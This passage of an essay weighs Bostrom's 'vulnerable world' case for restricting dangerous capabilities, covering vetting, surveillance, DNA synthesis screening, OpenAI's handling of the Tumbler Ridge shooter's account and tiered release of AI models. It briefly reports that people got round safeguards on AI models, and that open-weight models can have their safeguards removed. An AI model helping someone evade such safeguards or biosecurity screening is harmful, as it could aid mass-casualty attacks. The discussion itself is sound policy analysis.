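Nuclear programmes also forbid anyone to be alone with a weapon, a precaution that doesn't depend on predicting who is dangerous. If one person in a million is willing to misuse a weapon and the military pairs people at random, the chance that both members of a pair are willing is one in a trillion. Pairing fails if one person can deceive, overpower or shut out the other, as Lubitz did when he locked the captain out of the cockpit.

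Vetting also works only if people who are refused can't get the capability another way. A third of the attackers in the Secret Service's study were legally barred from having guns, but 38 of them used guns anyway. Some had stolen them, bought them from private sellers or got somebody else to buy them. Vetting is more useful in a laboratory, because select agents are harder to get than guns. It would be almost useless against Bostrom's bomb, because the bomb is made of glass, metal and a battery, which anyone can get.

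Vetting helps most in the early years that Bostrom described, when only a few specialists can use a technology. They have to apply for jobs, and employers can watch them at work. Once people could use the technology at home, someone willing to use it for mass destruction would have no reason to take a test. Bostrom values the early period mainly as time to prepare more lasting protection. Even in that period, vetting covers only people who work in the laboratories. If a tenth of those able to use the technology worked elsewhere and were just as willing, perfect vetting would still leave a tenth of the expected attempts.

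### Watching what people do

The alternative is to give people access and watch for suspicious conduct. This avoids judging someone by their personality or past, and it can catch a person who became dangerous after passing a check. In 2011, for example, a chemical supplier reported a suspicious order by Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, to the FBI. Investigators found that he was planning to build a bomb, and a court sentenced him to life in prison.

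Conduct can also be better evidence than character, if harmless people rarely behave the same way. Suppose an alarm goes off for half of the ten willing people and for one in 10,000 of the harmless ones. It would produce five correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 200 would be correct. The 99 per cent test catches more of the willing people, but this alarm produces few enough cases that investigators could realistically look into them all.

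Bostrom asks how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can distinguish them from things people should be free to do. That distinction is hard to make in biology, because research on a vaccine can look much like research on a weapon. To catch attackers who need only a short time and ordinary materials, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with AI checking the feeds for signs of an attack. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. His estimate excludes the loss of privacy and the danger of giving a government that much power.

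AI companies already watch for repeated dangerous requests, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting shows how hard it is to decide what to do about them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of the shooter's messages to ChatGPT. Before OpenAI banned her account in June 2025, about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police. Some thought she might be planning real violence, but managers and lawyers decided not to report her, partly because they took the messages for fantasy and partly to protect her privacy. Two days after the ban she was using another account, which OpenAI connected to the first only after the attack.

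OpenAI says its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting the police (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Lawsuits claim that the company's global affairs team overruled advice to alert the police, but OpenAI denies this (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The company has since changed its rules and says it would now report the account.

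The old threshold was probably too high. The Secret Service found that few attackers who threatened their targets said when or where they would attack, and it advises against waiting for such details. But a lower threshold also has a drawback, because the company could report many more people to the police. If one in 100,000 of a service's billion users wrote similar things, the company would report 10,000 people.

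### What mistakes cost

A wrong decision can end a harmless person's career, and some groups bear more of that risk than others. The select-agent rules exclude anyone ever committed to a mental institution, however long ago, and many visitors from countries the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues warn that overestimating someone's risk can lead to harmful interventions, stigma, needless surveillance and longer sentences.

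Harsh responses can also make dangerous people harder to find. Peterson and colleagues found that shooters who had received counselling had about seven times the odds of leaking their plans, and that leakage was more common among those who had been suicidal. They conclude that leakage is often a cry for help, and that punishing it will discourage others from speaking. Pilots who expect to lose their licence if they report depression have a similar reason to hide it.

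How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. A school or employer could reasonably act on a flag that is wrong 99 times in 100 if it leads only to a conversation with a counsellor. The same flag would be a poor reason to call the police or ban someone from a profession, unless the capability was so destructive that one missed attacker could kill millions.

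## When does the argument justify restricting access?

Restricting access to a dangerous capability makes the most sense when one attack could kill an enormous number of people, attackers have no easy substitute, and legitimate users can still get what they need. Checks on synthetic DNA orders come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Limits on AI models are harder to sustain because, by late 2026, models that anyone can download were only about three to seven months behind the best closed ones.

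### What a small willing fraction does to each response

A society can try to deter attackers, change what people want, keep the capability away from most people, or make attacks less harmful. The table compares these responses using invented numbers. Before any response, 100 million people have access, one in a million of them attempts an attack each year, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success kills 100,000 people.

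| Response | Attempts a year | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success | Expected deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 1 | 63% | 100,000 |
| Deterrence stops 80% of attempts | 20 | 0.2 | 18% | 20,000 |
| Changing motives halves the willing fraction | 50 | 0.5 | 39% | 50,000 |
| Only 1 million specialists keep access, and one attempt in 20 succeeds | 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 5,000 |
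| Defences prevent 90% of the deaths in each attack | 100 | 1 | 63% | 10,000 |

Deterrence would probably stop fewer than 80 per cent of attempts, since more than half of American mass shooters die in their attacks and many want to. Bostrom thinks that for a destructive enough technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every attacker. Deterrence should work better on extortionists, who need to be alive and free to spend the money, and on organisations with something to lose.

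Deterrence also requires the authorities to work out who was responsible, which is why *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on tracing biological attacks to their source. The US government took more than eight years to close the case of the anthrax letters, so an attacker today might not expect quick punishment. As the report's title suggests, resilience can also deter attacks. Somebody who is willing to die may still give up if they expect hospitals and health agencies to contain the outbreak.

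Changing people's motives helps little if many are willing to cause a catastrophe and one is enough. But Ćirković thinks that even partly reducing the number who are willing could gain time, and he proposes deradicalisation programmes and more resistance to totalitarian movements. Nobody knows how much these would reduce that number. They would be worth trying anyway, as would suicide prevention, because they do good even if nobody ever invents an easy weapon of mass destruction.

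In the table, restricting access reduces attempts the most, by a factor of 100. Successes fall only by a factor of 20, because the specialists who keep access are better at using the capability. A restriction can also make everyone else less able to use it. An amateur who can't buy a component or get expert help has to learn to do without it, and most amateurs would fail.

Defences such as vaccines don't require anyone to work out who is dangerous, and they also protect people from accidents and natural epidemics. They aren't always possible, though. Bostrom doubts that there can be an adequate defence against nuclear explosions.

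A society can combine these responses. If all four worked as well as in the table and didn't interfere with one another, expected deaths would fall from 100,000 a year to 50.

### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Most of these responses fail against Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb, because anyone could get the materials and some attackers don't mind dying. Bostrom also considers giving up dangerous research in advance. He thinks halting all technology would itself be a catastrophe, but that it makes sense to avoid particular lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and to speed up protective technologies. This approach doesn't help once somebody has discovered an easy bomb.

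He concludes that general protection against such inventions would require police who could stop almost any plot during its preparation. If a single release of a virus could kill billions, every country would need such a force. A country that refused because it valued privacy would endanger everybody else, so he also argues for a global authority strong enough to make it comply.

His illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", the device with cameras and microphones described in the discussion of vetting. When the AI detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

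Bostrom also imagines governments locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million worldwide were a plotter, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Keeping the number even that low would require far more accurate predictions than anyone can make today.

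The best part of Bostrom's argument is about timing. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anybody could use it to kill millions. A surveillance system would take years to build, so it could help only if it already existed. Bostrom suggests building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would make oppression more likely. To reduce that danger, he suggests designing the system to work only with permission from several independent bodies. He adds that a system built calmly might be safer than one a frightened government builds in a hurry after an attack. That is plausible, but after an attack the government could also seize control of the existing system.

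Bostrom writes that his paper will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of stronger policing and global government because people already know them well, and he warns readers not to infer that they are weak. He does mention that despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views, and a bad world government might be impossible to replace. But he doesn't weigh these dangers against the benefits, so the paper gives a reason for mass surveillance without concluding that anyone should introduce it. A reader makes much the same point in a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay that argues that Bostrom offers a one-size-fits-all remedy.

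### Replies to the Panopticon

Robin Hanson isn't satisfied with this defence. He argues that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers. He also cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". Weighing an unlikely catastrophe caused by too little government against one caused by too much is very hard, and he thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly. His objection is strong against the Panopticon, whose burdens would begin at once and whose main benefit depends on an invention that may never be made. It is much weaker against restrictions that impose only light burdens.

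Nielsen thinks we should be extremely hesitant to accept such a regime, but he asks whether surveillance could be designed to increase liberty. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would come with very strong guarantees that it protects privacy and freedom while detecting catastrophic plots. Apple knows more about him than the East German secret police knew about the typical citizen, and he is surprised by how little harm it seems to have done. He is also encouraged that most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try.

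The comparison with Apple isn't very reassuring, because Apple can't arrest anyone. A system for preventing attacks has to lead to searches and arrests, and if plotters are extremely rare, even honest officials would mostly investigate harmless people.

*Global Policy* published Bostrom's paper, a reply by Ćirković, and commentary by Hobson and Corry. Ćirković fears that heavy surveillance would radicalise more people, but he defends Bostrom against Hobson and Corry, who he thinks misunderstood the proposal. He reads Bostrom as willing to increase the risk of totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat.

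Ćirković's own proposal is to map possible technologies and learn in advance which ones are dangerous. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without monitoring every part because they know which parts tend to fail. One problem is that attackers could also use such a map. Nielsen notes that knowing the name of a dangerous technology can be almost enough to bring it about, and that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired some founders of today's leading AI companies.

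### Screening orders of synthetic DNA

Restricting one material or service is far less intrusive than watching everyone. Many biology laboratories order custom DNA from companies, and some make it on site with their own machines. A company can check whether an order matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. In 2019, Bostrom suggested going further and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, instead of letting anybody buy a machine.

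Screening of DNA orders has worked badly. *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* describes how Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether companies would supply pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Thirty-six of 38 providers filled the orders. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the researchers had only lightly disguised them. The pieces were not a working virus, and turning them into one would take considerable skill. But the test is good evidence that, in October 2023, screening would have stopped hardly anyone who made a small effort to avoid it.

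The US government has since tightened its rules. In April 2024 it made federal funding for life sciences research conditional on buying from companies that screen, and a May 2025 executive order told agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers. These suppliers have to verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that a government institute has tested. New machines must refuse any job that the software hasn't approved. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal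 funding for up to five years.

The policy doesn't apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding. This is a serious gap, because a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and other customers may decide to screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole US market, but neither had become law when NTI published its analysis in mid-November.

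王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Esvelt welcomes the policy but thinks determined people could still get around it. 王 also cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that the policy applies only in the United States, that there are many other ways to alter DNA, and that laboratories may keep their old machines.

Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt similar checks anyway if they want American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening.

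*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets 2030 targets for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of companies screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, a buyer would have a 72 per cent chance of refusal at each company. But a buyer who tried five companies would have an 81 per cent chance that at least one would accept. Reporting suspicious orders is therefore essential, because a report after the first refusal could lead to an investigation before the buyer tried again.

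### AI models and the open-weight limit

AI companies can restrict access by giving different people different versions of a model. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which use the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

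This arrangement lets some scientists use abilities that would be risky to give everyone. But members of the public may get around the safeguards, as most of the beginners in Zhang and colleagues' study seem to have done with earlier models. An approved organisation may also employ someone dangerous, as the anthrax letters suggest.

A larger problem is that other developers release open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor users, ban them or recall the model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

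If those gaps persist, an open-weight model could match Fable and Mythos 5.2 between about February and June 2027, several months before the new DNA rules take full effect. Neither estimate measures how much a model helps with biology, so the delay for biology could be longer or shorter. Developers could lengthen it by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. But once an open-weight model is good enough to guide a beginner through an attack, keeping better models closed does little to prevent that attack. The United States couldn't solve this alone, since the leading open-weight model is Chinese.

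### What to do with the time

Delaying access by a few months is worthwhile mainly if someone uses the time to develop defences. Suppose widespread access to a model would create a 1 per cent yearly chance of a major attack, and an effective defence is two years away. Without restriction, the risk of an attack before the defence was ready would be about 2 per cent. A six-month delay would reduce this to about 1.5 per cent. If nobody were working on a defence, the same delay would only postpone the danger.

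*How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank the Institute for Progress, describes DNA screening as a way of "buying time for defenses". According to 王, Gronvall would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for natural or deliberate epidemics. Bostrom lists disease monitoring and better air filtration among the technologies to speed up. The time could also go towards closing the gaps in DNA screening, which would remain useful after AI models spread because nobody can download a physical piece of DNA.

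### What restrictions cost

Dangerous research and useful research often need the same tools. IFP notes that cheap synthesis let the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention build a synthetic Ebola virus and test more quickly whether treatments worked. A rule that blocked this work could have led to more deaths. Monrad and colleagues therefore make cheap and easy access for legitimate customers one of their targets.

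Whether a restriction is justified depends heavily on how deadly an attack would be. Suppose a restriction delays medical research enough to cause 1,000 deaths a year, but halves the chance of an attack. If an attack would kill 10 million people, the restriction saves lives overall as long as the yearly chance of an attack without it is above one in 5,000. If an attack would kill 100,000, the chance has to be above one in 50. Righetti's estimate for a deliberate epidemic, about one in 670 a year, lies between these two thresholds.

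Critics can fairly object that nobody has shown how many people would cause mass destruction. This is a good reason to reject a restriction that has large downsides and is justified only if the estimate is high. It is a weaker reason to reject a restriction that causes ten deaths a year, which would be worthwhile in the first example even if the yearly chance of an attack were only one in 500,000.

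### Are the people in control any safer?

Restricting a capability leaves it with governments, companies or approved experts, some of whom may be dangerous too. Suppose 0.1 per cent of leaders would misuse a weapon of mass destruction, a thousand times Bostrom's guess for people in general. If only one leader controlled the weapon, the risk of misuse would be one in 1,000. But if 100 million ordinary people had it, Bostrom's rate would imply about 100 attackers.

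A risk of one in 1,000 per leader is still high for a weapon that could destroy civilisation, and it adds up to about 2 per cent over twenty successive leaders. Requiring several people to agree could make the risk far smaller. If three of five leaders had to agree and each decided independently, each of the ten possible groups of three would have a one-in-a-billion chance of all being willing. The total risk would be about one in 100 million.

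But leaders rarely decide independently. They may belong to the same party, rely on the same intelligence or owe their jobs to the same person. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a crisis in which each leader has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to misuse the weapon, and that none would be willing otherwise. Each leader's overall chance of being willing is still one in 1,000, but the chance that at least three of the five agree rises to about one in 12,000, more than 8,000 times the earlier figure. If one leader can intimidate the others, the committee is no safer than that leader alone.

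Shared fear is especially likely between rival states, and a committee drawn from one government offers little protection against it. Members from different countries or parties would be more independent, but they might fail to agree in an emergency.

Leaders can also abuse a capability without killing anyone, for example by using surveillance to suppress their opponents. Nielsen is extremely uneasy that technological solutions transfer power to the people who build and understand the technology. Tiered AI release does this, because a company decides who may use its most capable systems. Hopkins identifies a related risk in DNA screening, where the industry could gain too much influence over its regulators. Independent audits and a right of appeal would reduce both problems but not remove them.

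### When the case is strong, weak or fails

The case for restriction is strong when a single success could kill millions, the capability depends on something that few suppliers control, and approved users can get it without much delay. Universal screening of DNA synthesis orders would largely meet these conditions, provided that other countries adopted it and attackers couldn't easily switch to another method. Such a restriction could be justified even if far fewer than one in a million people were willing to use the capability for mass destruction.

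The argument for restricting access is weak when attacks would do limited damage, many harmless people need the capability, or a substitute will soon be available. Blocking most biology questions on a closed AI model would be hard to defend for long if an open-weight model answered them equally well. A short restriction could still be sensible if governments and companies used the delay to prepare.

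Restriction fails when the means are already everywhere, as in the easy-nukes story, or when the people enforcing it are more likely to cause a catastrophe than the people they exclude. In the first case, only defences or intensive policing could help. If no defence were possible, the choice would be between something like the Panopticon and the loss of many cities, though no known technology forces that choice today.
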